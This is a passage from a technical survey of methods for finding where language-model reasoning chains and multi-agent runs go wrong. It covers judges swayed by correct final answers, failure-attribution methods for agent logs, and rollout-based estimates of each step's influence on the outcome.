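The labels for these solutions are also less certain than those for solutions with wrong answers. The lead author settled 16 of the 24. The people who set the final labels knew the reference answers, so they may have missed subtle errors in other solutions with right answers. The swap experiment depends less on these labels because it compares verdicts on the same text. None of the errors was designed to deceive a judge, so neither experiment measures how well judges would detect sabotage.

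### Judges that work out the answer themselves

A judge that can solve the problem itself can still compare conclusions when the reference answer is withheld. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took mathematics problems with sound solutions and made 1,001 cases with correct answers but flawed reasoning. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted a necessary step, or had a model replace the reasoning with a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions without a reference answer.

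All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. As graders, they recognised between 25.2% (OpenAI's o1) and 83.4% (Claude Fable 5) of the altered solutions as flawed. When both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, each model recognised at least 97.4% of the solutions as flawed. Sun and colleagues call the difference between solving and grading a production-evaluation gap.

One problem asks how many hours of a 52-hour show Jake watches on Friday. The shuffled solution begins by adding 22 and 11 hours, before working out either number. GPT-5.4 solved the problem itself, got the same answer of 19 hours, and called the order "not ideal". It then gave the solution full marks, although the instructions included an example of a shuffled solution that deserved one mark out of three.

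Every statement in that solution is true, so the test uses a broader idea of sound reasoning than the physics study does. It is also debatable how much a deleted step matters when a reader can easily supply it. People did little better than chance on those cases.

Overall, people showed a much smaller gap than the models. In one test, 195 adults solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly marked down 74.5% of the altered solutions. They saw only school problems, while the models' scores also include competition problems, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

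To test whether the right answer caused the lenient grades, Sun and colleagues added 1 to the final answers of altered solutions that four open models had accepted. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model, although the reasoning was the same. Replacing only the models' internal representations of the answer had a similar effect in most cases. These results show that the answer strongly affects the verdict. They are weaker evidence about how the models judged the steps, because the new answer was itself an error that a careful judge should have rejected.

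Process reward models had a similar weakness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of the altered solutions with right answers. The two sets contain different kinds of flaws, which may explain some of the difference.

### Does the answer help to find the step?

When a judge has already been told that an attempt failed, the reference answer may still help it locate the error. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Who&When, their collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. GPT-4o tried to identify the decisive step by reading the whole run at once, checking one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half of the run contained the error.

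| Reading method | Automatically built teams, with answer | Without | Hand-built team, with answer | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

When the judge was shown the correct answer, step accuracy fell in two of these six comparisons and was unchanged in another, although Zhang and colleagues describe the answer as helpful in every case. The clear gains were for the automatically built teams when the judge examined the run in smaller parts. The differences for the hand-built team probably amount to one run each.

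Later models gave similarly mixed results in *AgenTracer* (2025), which introduces a model trained to find decisive steps. On failed mathematics runs, showing the judge the correct answer raised step accuracy from 26.6% to 35.8% for GPT-4.1 but lowered it from 46.0% to 38.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The study suggests that the answer may sometimes mislead the judge. One possible reason is that the answer draws attention to where the wrong result appears.

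Ling and colleagues found that showing the judge the correct answer made almost no difference on written solutions from PRMBench. They gave four models the same solutions with and without the correct final answer, and grouped the errors into three broad kinds. Of the 12 comparisons, 11 showed no significant difference and one showed a tiny gain. Across all the errors, seeing the answer changed how often a model found the first faulty step by about one percentage point at most.

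### When it is rational to trust the answer

A judge can reasonably give weight to a reliable answer. In the physics collection, 107 of the 237 solutions were flawed, or 45%. Among the 154 with right answers, 24 were flawed, or 16%. Suppose a solution has a suspicious feature that is three times as common in flawed solutions as in sound ones. If the judge isn't shown the correct answer, the odds of an error are 3 × 107/130, a probability of 71%. If it is shown the correct answer and the solution's answer matches, the odds are 3 × 24/130, a probability of 36%. The judge could reasonably flag the solution in the first case and pass it in the second.

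Yeadon and colleagues accept this point but object that the resulting score combines two abilities, so anyone who reads it as a measure of how well the judge checks reasoning will overestimate the judge. This matters most when a model reaches an acceptable result by unacceptable means, because the result gives the judge a reason to trust the reasoning. It also matters when no reference answer exists, because the judge loses part of the measured ability.

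An evaluation should therefore report how the judge performs without the answer, with separate results for flawed chains that reach right and wrong answers. It should report localisation as well as detection. It should also report the false alarm rate, because a judge can catch nearly every error by flagging almost everything. In the physics study, DeepSeek V4 Flash, when not shown the answer, caught 97% of the flawed solutions but passed only 8% of the sound ones.

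Scoring a rule that only compares answers would show how much of the detection score could come from the conclusion alone. Yeadon and colleagues also recommend repeating the test with a false certified answer, which takes little extra work because the chains stay the same. If a judge can easily solve the problems, hiding the answer removes little of the advantage, so flawed chains with right answers are a more informative test.

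## Working back from a visible failure to its source

Someone who knows that an attempt failed can work backwards from the wrong result. But a mistake may look reasonable where the model makes it and show only in its consequences. A model bases each step on the text before it, so the steps after a mistake can follow sensibly from a false premise, as the last two steps of the pen chain do. Researchers call this error propagation.

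Muru Zhang and colleagues described an early example in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). The tested models often began with a wrong yes-or-no answer and then made false claims to justify it. When asked about those claims separately, the models identified many of them as false. A false statement late in a chain of reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, because the model may have made the statement to support an earlier wrong answer.

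Failures are harder to trace in agents because an agent's mistakes also change what it sees next. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicks in the wrong place at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. The agent spends the later steps trying to recover and goes wrong again. A judge that scores each step separately may well pick one of the recovery attempts, because it looks worse than a single wrong click. The paper calls this downstream contamination.

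### Testing a step against the one that follows

Wang and colleagues designed PRO (Progression-aware Reasoning Origin) to find the source of an error in a written chain. It prompts an ordinary language model and needs no extra training. As an example, the pen chain without its corrected slip has four steps: "Four pens cost £12", "The discount is £0.75", "That leaves £11.25 to pay" and "The change is £8.75".

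PRO first tests whether the question and the earlier steps support each step. A hasty judge might accept the £0.75, because the question mentions both 25% and £3. The remaining steps follow from that figure, so a checker that used only this test would then pass the whole chain.

PRO also tests whether each step is a valid basis for the next one. The discount step passes the test of support but fails this one, because it calculates a quarter of the price of one pen, and the next step subtracts that amount from the £12 total for all four.

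A disagreement of this kind does not always indicate an error, because a step sometimes draws on something much earlier rather than on the step just before it. PRO therefore splits the two neighbouring steps into smaller inferences and checks them again. It moves on if the disagreement disappears, and flags the step if the disagreement remains or if the step fails the support test outright.

The alarm marks where the failure became visible, which may not be where it began. The model reads the whole chain and proposes possible sources. PRO keeps at most five, always including the step with the alarm. It rewrites each candidate and repeats both tests on the new version. The model then chooses a source, considering the order of the candidates, the position of the alarm and the results of the rewrites.

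PRO doesn't regenerate the later steps after a rewrite, so a good correction can be inconsistent with them. For example, £3 is the correct discount, but it doesn't lead to the £11.25 in the next step. A rewrite that restores consistency is therefore some evidence of the failure's source, but much weaker evidence than regenerating the later steps would provide.

Wang and colleagues prove two theorems about the first alarm, before any closer reading. The first is that adding the test of fit never delays the first alarm, and in some chains brings it earlier. In the pen example, the test of support alone never raises an alarm, but the two tests together raise one at the discount. The second is that no rule based only on the test of support can find the first alarm in every chain, because two chains can pass that test at every step and still differ in whether their first step fits the second.

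Both results follow almost directly from the definitions, because adding a second reason to raise an alarm can make the first alarm earlier but not later. Neither result concerns the source of the error, and an earlier alarm may be false. Experiments must determine whether PRO is better at finding sources.

The table compares PRO with Graph of Verification, a checker that tests each part of a chain only against what came before it. The figures are averages over four models. The school problems come from ProcessBench. The medical set has 225 original chains and 225 copies, each with an error the researchers inserted.

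| | Forward checker | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| School problems: names the right step in a flawed chain | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| School problems: passes a sound chain | 95.2% | 93.3% |
| Medical questions: names the right step in a flawed chain | 25.7% | 36.9% |
| Medical questions: passes a sound chain | 77.4% | 69.8% |

On school problems the two methods are nearly equal. PRO's average gain in F1 is about 0.6 points, and with one of the four models it does slightly worse. On medical questions PRO finds many more errors but also rejects more chains that are sound.

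In one test, a model added numbers in a triangle layer by layer. PRO scored 1 point below the forward checker on the smallest triangles and 10 points above it on the largest (56.5 against 46.6). This fits the idea that PRO helps when errors pass through more steps, but the test used only one model.

The final choice among candidates matters most. In a test on the school problems with one model, PRO named the right step in 68.1% of flawed chains. Without the final choice, the figure fell to 44.9%, below the 56.3% for a version with none of PRO's three additions. More alarms evidently reduce accuracy if the checker has no good way to decide what caused them.

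One of the medical chains concerns a boy with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported claim about the cause, steps 3 and 4 look plausible, and step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a diuretic. The forward checker flagged step 5, while PRO picked step 2, which matches the label. But it's hard to see how a premature claim about the cause would lead the model to write "furosemide" instead of "insulin", so these may be two separate mistakes.

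### Three ways to read an agent's log

The log of an agent run is often longer than a written solution and mixes the work of several agents with the output of their tools. The 184 failed runs in Who&When, the benchmark on which Zhang and colleagues tested their judges, come from 127 systems. A program assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, and each of these runs has at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and the longest has 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step.

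GPT-4o searched these logs by reading the whole log at once, reading step by step until something looked like a mistake, or repeatedly halving the log. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and reading step by step worked best for naming the step, with 14.2%. Both headline figures are averages across the two groups of runs, with and without the correct answer.

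Each procedure has a weakness that comes from how it reads the log. A judge that stops at the first suspicious step can't take into account whether the agents later repaired it. Reading the whole log provides that context, but the judge then has trouble picking out one step in a long text, and on average its choice was less accurate than a random one. With halving, one wrong choice permanently discards the half that contains the right step. A log of 128 steps takes seven choices, so if each were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the search would succeed about 48% of the time.

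Step accuracy on the hand-built team rose from 7.9% to 12.3% when GPT-4o combined two procedures, first reading the whole log to name the agent at fault and then checking only that agent's steps. All three basic procedures got worse as logs grew, and their step accuracy was close to zero on runs of 93 steps or more.

### Following the links between steps

Later methods try to reconstruct which steps used the results of earlier steps. *DeFA* takes some of these links from the format of the log, which connects a request to a tool with its reply. A language model reads the log to find the rest, such as a calculation that uses a number from an earlier page. The model then lists steps that may conflict with the task, traces where each got its information and how later steps used it, and chooses the source of the failure from the steps it has connected.

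The film-rankings run shows why this helps. The agents had to count the films that two rankings share, and step 19 gives five instead of the correct six. The table from step 12 puts *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, a second agent puts *Wonder Woman 1984* in the domestic top ten and omits *Demon Slayer*, which is one of the six shared films.

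The links run from step 12 to step 16 to step 19. The wrong number in step 19 is only repeated from earlier, and the table supplied in step 12 contained the right entry. A judge has to compare that table with the second agent's interpretation of it to see that the mistake arose at step 16.

The links seem to matter. *DeFA* reports that removing the links between candidate steps, while keeping the steps the same, lowered step accuracy on Who&When from 52.7% to 40.2%. Even with the links, the final choice is a weak point. The labelled step was among the candidates in 83.2% of runs, so in about three runs out of ten the model could have chosen the right step but chose another.

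In *FALAT*, a model first reads the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer, but not the agents' intermediate steps. It then writes down what a good attempt would involve and what could go wrong, so that it forms expectations before the agents' reasoning can influence them.

The method then cuts the log into consecutive windows and describes each at three levels of detail: as a stage of the work, as a series of decisions, and as the raw record. It looks first for stages that depart from the expectation, then for suspicious decisions within those stages, and checks those decisions against the raw record.

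Next, the model labels the links between the suspicious steps. In the pen chain, step 2 corrects step 1, so step 1 is no longer a candidate. Steps 4 and 5 only follow up on step 3, so the model traces the error back to step 3. Other labels mark repetitions, dead ends, unrelated steps and steps that introduce a new deviation. The model keeps at most three candidates and judges whether correcting each one would have produced the right answer. Finally, it compares its choice with the two steps on either side and argues for and against each, because a judge that has settled on a plausible step tends to defend it.

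The three-level description contributed most. Without it, step accuracy fell from 42.0% to 31.7% on the automatically built teams and from 22.2% to 17.2% on the hand-built one. Removing the initial expectation lowered step accuracy by 5.5 points on the automatically built teams and made no real difference on the hand-built one.

A failure can come from a single mistake whose effects spread, or from a loop, such as an agent repeating the same fruitless search until its steps run out. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that searches for both patterns. EMFA finds the step that states the wrong answer and traces the information in it back through the log. It then goes forward through the connected steps to identify where an error enters, changes or disappears. A separate search looks for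 loops and the step that started each one.

Without the search for loops, EMFA's step accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3% on the automatically built teams but hardly changed on the hand-built team. Some of the drop may have occurred because that version also had at most two candidates to choose from instead of four.

All three methods use a model to judge whether a correction would have made the run succeed, and none of them reruns the agents to check. If the model misinterprets or misses a link, that judgment can be wrong too.

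### Reading the log again

A judge can also settle on an explanation before it has read enough. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools for opening the files of a failed run. After a judge's first diagnosis, a prompt told it to challenge that diagnosis and look for evidence it had not examined. The judge did this three times. In a control, the prompt only asked it to reconsider.

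The largest gain was on 50 failed runs whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens. Searching further raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 from 0.471 to 0.608, while reconsidering raised it only to 0.479. GPT-5.5's F1 rose from 0.356 to 0.569 either way, so the extra turn apparently helped more than the instruction to search. This score measures whether the judge identified the type of root cause, and naming the exact place is harder. On 33 research runs, searching further raised the number of errors located from 3 to 5 for Opus 4.8 and from 6 to 8 for GPT-5.5.

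Rereading hurt performance on short logs. On the automatically built teams in Who&When, where the median log has 2,400 tokens, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.516 to 0.437. The judge had probably read everything the first time, so the repeated challenges only pressured it to change its answer. Rereading also brought no gain on the longest third of the 50 large records, though these might be expected to have the most unread evidence.

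Voting among separate diagnoses worked less well than the continued search. On another set of long runs, a vote among four independent diagnoses by Opus 4.8 had an F1 of 0.430, compared with 0.482 for a single diagnosis and 0.543 for the continued search. The four diagnoses cost $6.52 per run, and the continued search cost $3.43.

### Finding the step without step labels

Training a model to recognise decisive steps requires many runs in which someone has marked the step. It is much easier to learn only that a run failed, and SOAP, a method from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, uses runs with only that label. The method relies on the internal activity of an open-weight model while it reads a log, and this model can be different from the one behind the agents.

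As it reads, the model represents each step as a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers collect the vectors from a set of failed runs and use singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which they point. Since most steps even in a failed run are ordinary, these directions mostly reflect ordinary behaviour. The researchers select a band of directions, and a step v gets the score

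S = 1 / (q(v) + ε)

where q(v) is the average squared projection of v onto the directions in the band and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A step that has little in common with the band gets a high score.

Downstream contamination could still give a late step the highest score. SOAP therefore uses the model's attention, which indicates how much the model draws on each earlier step when it processes a later one. The new score of step i is

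S′ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

where Bᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much attention each pays to step i, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a wrong click scores 0.8, the first attempt to recover 0.5, and the last attempt 0.9. The first attempt gives the click a weight of 1 and the last gives it 0.8, so B for the click is (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9)/1.8, or 0.68. With γ = 0.6, the click rises to 1.21, the first attempt rises to 1.04, and the last attempt stays at 0.9.

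Only one step comes after the second-to-last step, so the average gives the second-to-last step the same bonus whether the last step depends on it heavily or hardly at all.

On the automatically built teams in Who&When, the adjustment raised step accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%. On a larger collection of 2,226 runs, it added only 0.4 points to 61.4%. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also still used labelled runs, a fifth of each collection, to choose the band and other settings. The choice of band greatly affects accuracy. When they used all the directions instead, the score without the attention adjustment identified only 12.2% of the steps.

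Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get a score from two versions of the same model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. For a token a that follows the text s, the score is

A(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)]

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the later and earlier versions give to the token, and β is a constant. If training has made an action more likely, the action probably helps to complete tasks. The step with the lowest combined score is the suspected error. On the hand-built team in Who&When, this came close to the specially trained model from *AgenTracer*. The method needs both versions of the model, and developers often don't publish the earlier one.

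### Accuracy and cost in late 2026

By October 2026, the best methods identified the decisive step in about half of the Who&When runs. The last column of the table gives the average of the two groups, weighted by their number of runs, except for *DeFA*, which reports a single score for all the runs.

| Method | Model | Automatically built teams | Hand-built team | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
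| One step at a time, without the answer (2025) | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| *FALAT* | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| *FALAT* | DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% | 35.2% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| *DeFA* | GLM-5.2 | | | 52.7% |

The ranking is rough because the models differ and SOAP was tested on only half the runs. *DeFA* reached 72.3% in identifying the responsible agent, compared with 53.5% in 2025.

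Newer models explain part of the progress. With the old step-by-step procedure, GLM-5.2 found the right step in 27.2% of runs, about twice GPT-4o's share. But EMFA more than tripled the 2025 result while still using GPT-4o, so the procedure matters too. EMFA includes rules for recurring disputes about blame, such as whether to blame whoever wrote a faulty plan or the agent that carried it out. These rules may fit this benchmark's annotations better than they would fit failures elsewhere.

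The methods also differ in how much computation they need. In 2025, GPT-4o used about 17,000 tokens to read a whole log from the hand-built team, 35,000 to search it by halving and 88,000 to go through it step by step. *DeFA* makes nearly nine model calls for each run, some using summaries instead of the full log. SOAP avoids much of this computation because it generates no text, but it needs access to a model's internal activity and a set of earlier failures. A dozen failures were enough for it to reach 43.4% on the automatically built teams.

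Long runs remain the main weakness. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, *DeFA* found the right step only 17.2% of the time. *FALAT* can miss a link between distant windows. SOAP's model reads at most 8,192 tokens at a time and drops the oldest steps of longer logs, so a late failure may have no measurable connection to the early step that caused it.

A simple prompt does almost as well as *DeFA* at showing someone where to start reading. With GLM-5.2, a single reading of the whole log identified the exact step in 17.9% of runs, compared with 52.7% for *DeFA*, but it came within three steps of the labeled step in 68.5% of runs, compared with 71.7%. Coming that close is easy in most of the runs because they have at most ten steps.

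A diagnosis can also help if a program acts on it. *DeFA* gave its reports to a system that writes instructions for an agent based on the agent's past failures. On a set of 100 spreadsheet tasks, the agents' success rate was 6 to 15 percentage points higher with these reports than with the system's own failure analysis. The experiment didn't include reports from the other methods, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from naming the right step and how much from describing the failure more fully.

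## Resampling from each step to see where the outcome changes

Anyone who can run the model can measure whether a different step would have led to the right answer, which a judge tracing a failure backwards has to guess. They cut the chain after each step, let the model finish the problem many times from there, and count how many of these rollouts reach the right answer. If the count falls sharply from one cut to the next, the step between the two cuts is a candidate for the decisive step.

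### The value of a prefix

The value of a prefix, V, is the probability that a rollout from it ends with the right answer. Shen and colleagues used the same quantity to define an agent's decisive step.

Suppose a model sometimes notices the misread discount in the pen chain and goes back, and V is 0.70 after each of the first two steps and 0.10 after step 3. This drop of 0.60 suggests that step 3 is the decisive one. The false £14 in step 1 causes no drop because the model always corrects it in this example.

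Nobody can observe V directly. The estimate is the share of n rollouts that succeed, and its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(V(1 − V) / n)

The standard error of an estimate of V is largest when V is one half, where it is about 0.11 with 20 rollouts and 0.05 with 100. A drop is the difference between two estimates, so its error is usually larger. With 20 rollouts at each cut, a drop from 0.70 to 0.10 is about five times its error of roughly 0.12, but a drop from 0.55 to 0.45 is smaller than its error of about 0.16. Making the smaller drop twice as large as its error would take about 200 rollouts at each cut.

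Longer chains are also more likely to show an apparent drop by chance. If V stayed at 0.50 throughout a chain of 64 steps, the largest apparent drop with 20 rollouts per cut would usually be 0.3 or more. A simple way to check whether a drop is real is to run new rollouts at the suspicious cuts.

### Using rollouts to label steps

Developers have used prefix values to label training data without human annotators. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. A model called the completer continued eight times from each step of about 440,000 solutions. Each step can then get a soft label, which is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer, or a hard label, which is 1 if any rollout reaches it and 0 otherwise.

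Hard labels depend on the number of rollouts, because the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − V)ⁿ. After the misread discount, where V is 0.10, this chance is 34% with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 81% with 16. More rollouts therefore make the misreading more likely to count as correct. Wang, Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared labels with their own judgements of 160 steps from school problems. Hard labels matched their judgements 86% of the time with four rollouts, but less often with more. Soft labels moved closer to their judgements as rollouts increased.

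Testing every step takes a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues labelled nearly a million steps this way, with eight rollouts each, and used about 23,040 hours of A100 processor time, which is more than two and a half years on a single processor.

### Searching by halves

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the computation needed with OmegaPRM, a method that looks only for the first error. It takes a solution with a wrong answer and samples rollouts from the midpoint. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second. If none does, it searches the first half. It repeats the test on the remaining half until one step is left.

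For a chain of 64 steps with 16 rollouts per test, binary search takes 6 tests and 96 rollouts, compared with 1,024 rollouts to test every step. Luo and colleagues used eight rollouts per test and split an average solution into 16 pieces by length, ignoring sentence boundaries. The stretch of text their method finds may therefore not match any one step of the argument.

OmegaPRM also keeps the rollouts from each search and uses the failed ones to start new searches. It prioritizes failures that began from a prefix with a high value, since these contain mistakes the model could have avoided. With the same amount of computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from testing every step.

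The search assumes that some rollout succeeds from every prefix before the error and that none succeeds from any prefix that includes it. The assumption can hold even if the value rises before the error. In one illustration from Luo and colleagues, the value rises from 0.25 after step 4 to 0.50 after step 6, then falls to 0 at step 7, and the search finds step 7.

Two searches of the same chain can identify different steps if the chain nearly fails and then recovers. Suppose V starts at 0.60 in a chain of 64 steps and falls to 0.05 when the model makes a mistake at step 25. The model corrects the mistake at step 36, which brings V back to 0.60, but it misreads a condition at step 50 and V falls to 0. The search tests step 32 first. There is a 44% chance that all 16 rollouts fail, in which case the search moves to the first half and can never reach step 50. Otherwise, it will almost certainly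 find step 50. Testing every step would reveal both drops.

The search can also stop too late. If V stays at 0.10 after a real error, 16 rollouts will include at least one success 81% of the time, and the search will then continue to later steps.

### Measuring the influence of a single sentence

Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM only check whether rollouts reach the right answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence changes the whole distribution of answers, which doesn't require a reference answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and chose ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one chain with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences.

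One way to measure a sentence's influence that takes little compute is to interrupt the model after that sentence and make it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times at each sentence. By this measure, sentences that carry out calculations had the most influence. But the method can understate the importance of an early decision, because the model has to answer before doing the work that the decision leads to. If the model states a good plan at sentence 10 and needs 30 more sentences to carry it out, a forced answer after sentence 10 may still be wrong.

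Full resampling lets the model do that work. The researchers sampled 100 rollouts with the original sentence in place and 100 from just before it, where the model writes a new sentence and continues. Let q(a) be the share of rollouts that end in answer a after the original sentence, and p(a) the share after a replacement. The influence of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

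summed over all the answers. It is zero when the two sets of shares are equal and grows as they move apart.

Many replacements just reword the original sentence, which hides that sentence's influence. Bogdan and colleagues therefore calculate p only from replacements with a different meaning. They use a separate model to turn each sentence into a vector, and count two sentences as different if their vectors are less similar than the median pair in the data.

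In the pen chain, suppose we sample 100 rollouts from the end of step 2. In 20 of them, the third step repeats the misreading, and 2 of these still reach £11. Of the other 80, 68 reach £11. The success rate is 70% over all 100 rollouts and 85% if we filter out the 20 that repeat the misreading, compared with 10% after the original step 3. If we only distinguish £11 from any other answer, D is 1.03 without the filter and 1.55 with it, using natural logarithms.

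The filter matters more when a model nearly always makes the same mistake. Suppose 95 of the 100 rollouts repeat the misreading, and the success rates within each group stay the same. The overall success rate before step 3 is then about 14%, barely above the 10% after it, so an unfiltered comparison would show almost no influence. The other five would show the effect of the misreading, but they are too few for a reliable estimate.

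With full resampling and the filter, the most influential sentences were those that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those where the model backtracked. Calculations and recalled facts had less influence. This may be because a plan largely determines which calculations follow, so replacing a single calculation seldom changes the course of the chain.

One chain shows how resampling and forced answers differ. The problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits need four binary digits each, which gives 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so it needs only three digits and the right answer is 19. The share of rollouts that reach 19 falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. At sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share rises sharply. Forcing an answer at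 sentence 13 doesn't reveal this change because the model has not yet done the conversion.

Sentence 13 is the most important sentence in the chain, but it corrects the reasoning. D measures the size of a change but not its direction, so anyone looking for an error also has to check whether the share of right answers fell. Bogdan and colleagues didn't mark which sentences were false, so their results don't show that errors tend to occur in plans.

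Resampling a chain of average length takes roughly 30 million tokens if each rollout is about as long as the rest of the original chain. Using the model's attention to find influential sentences takes far fewer rollouts, but the results had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those from resampling.

### Finding forks with fewer rollouts

Forking-path analysis looks for sudden changes at an even finer scale, token by token. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow and colleagues considered every token with at least a 5% chance of coming next at each position in a chain, and sampled 30 rollouts from each. They weighted the resulting answers by the probability of the token that led to them, then used a statistical test to find where the weighted answers changed abruptly along the chain.

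In tests with GPT-3.5, the share of reasoning chains with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% for a coin-flipping puzzle to 63% for a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, with 27% for school mathematics. The change can happen at a single digit. In a physics question, the model wrote a formula whose value was 8.9 but then gave the acceleration as 9.8. It had a 54% chance of writing 9 as the first digit and a 29% chance of writing 8, and the distribution of answers narrowed sharply at that point.

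Other forks are harder to interpret. In a problem about electricity use, the model could follow "weekly consumption" with an opening parenthesis or with "by". Neither is a mistake, but the most likely answer was $3,528 after the parenthesis and $504 after "by". The right answer was 21.

The analysis used about a million tokens per chain, so Bigelow and colleagues covered only about 30 questions per task. In *Forking Fast* (August 2026), they tried to get similar results from fewer rollouts. They first confirmed that the variation between repeated measurements is almost entirely sampling noise, so halving it by sampling alone takes four times as many rollouts.

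Neighbouring positions usually have almost the same distribution of answers, so the method can pool their rollouts. It first looks for abrupt changes in the distribution and divides the chain there. Within each segment, it averages the results from nearby positions, giving the closest ones the most weight. It doesn't average across boundaries, because that would make an abrupt change look gradual.

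The researchers tested the method on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. With five rollouts at every token, the pooled estimates were about as accurate as 110 rollouts without pooling. At 100 rollouts, the gain was only 1.6-fold because there was less noise to remove. Combining pooling with sampling at intervals cut the total computation to about an eighth, with a small increase in error.

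These savings come mostly from the flat parts of a chain, but someone looking for a decisive step cares about the forks. At forks where the distributions differed by at least 0.20, pooling was slightly less accurate than using the raw results. The method also missed forks when the sampled positions were far apart. Near forks, with 30 rollouts per position, the average error rose from 0.07 when the researchers sampled every four tokens to 0.16 when they sampled every 16. A sensible compromise may be to use this method to find a region likely to contain a fork and then sample heavily within it. The method is also untested on rollouts longer than 1,536 tokens.

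### Early errors and late ones

If early plans shape the rest of a chain, a bad start should be hard to recover from. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, using problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They defined the first step as everything a model writes before it first uses the word "Alternatively", which can be a long passage. To judge whether that step was right, they stopped the model there and made it answer. When the early answer was wrong, the full chain's accuracy was on average 40% lower than when the early answer was right. The correlation between early and final correctness was 0.60.

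This evidence is limited because a first step counts as incorrect whenever it leads to a wrong early answer, even though the step may contain no false statement and just be unfinished. Both answers are also more likely to be wrong on hard problems, but the gap remained when the researchers grouped problems by difficulty.

In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues took the concluding explanation from a correct chain, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and gave the rest to the model as its first step. In one version they also changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was 94.8% accurate with the correct version and 28.5% accurate with the altered version, while Qwen3-8B was 71.4% and 37.0% accurate. These models evidently had trouble recovering from a bad start, but the altered text was nearly a complete solution, so the test is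 weaker evidence about the opening lines of an ordinary chain.

The effect was smaller when the bad start came from a real attempt. The researchers collected faulty first steps for 53 problems and gave them to eight open models. Most models' accuracy was 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower than when they started from the question alone. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, did equally well either way.

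Early text can still help decide which chains to continue. Liao and colleagues started 64 chains for each problem, scored the first 512 tokens of each with a process reward model, and finished only the best 16. A majority vote over those 16 was about as accurate as a vote over all 64, and the whole procedure used less than 30% of the tokens.

Some chains go wrong much later. *Beyond the Last Answer* (Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem, 2025) splits chains at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and has the model continue once from the end of each part. In some cases most of the continuations reached the right answer although the original chain did not, which suggests that the original went wrong near the end.

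Taking the most common answer from these continuations improved accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on AIME 2024, or about four problems out of 30. Some of this gain may come simply from voting over many answers. One continuation per cut is too few to measure the value at any point, so the pattern across a chain is more informative than any single change.

### Returning to the error during training

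The text before a known error can be used as a starting point for training. Samanta and colleagues do this in Self-Reset Policy Optimization. The model attempts a problem until it fails, then rereads the failed chain and identifies the first incorrect step. It returns to the point just before that step and samples four new continuations. Training rewards the continuations that reach the right answer. Because all four share the same beginning, training changes only how the model writes the new text. The model also makes four attempts from the start of the problem.

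Ordinary training on final answers penalizes every step in a failed chain equally, including the sound ones. Resets avoid this, and Samanta and colleagues prove that choosing the starting points well reduces the number of samples needed. If only a tenth of the points in a model's chains leave room for improvement, a method that identifies those points needs about a hundredth as many samples for the theorem's guarantee as one that picks points at random. The theorem assumes that the method identifies them perfectly, which a model searching its own work cannot do.

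In the experiments, resetting to a random step did about as well as ordinary training, but resetting to the step the model named did better. On a set of coding problems, it reached the same success rate two to three times faster. On ten tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, the method had the best result on seven with one model and six with another.

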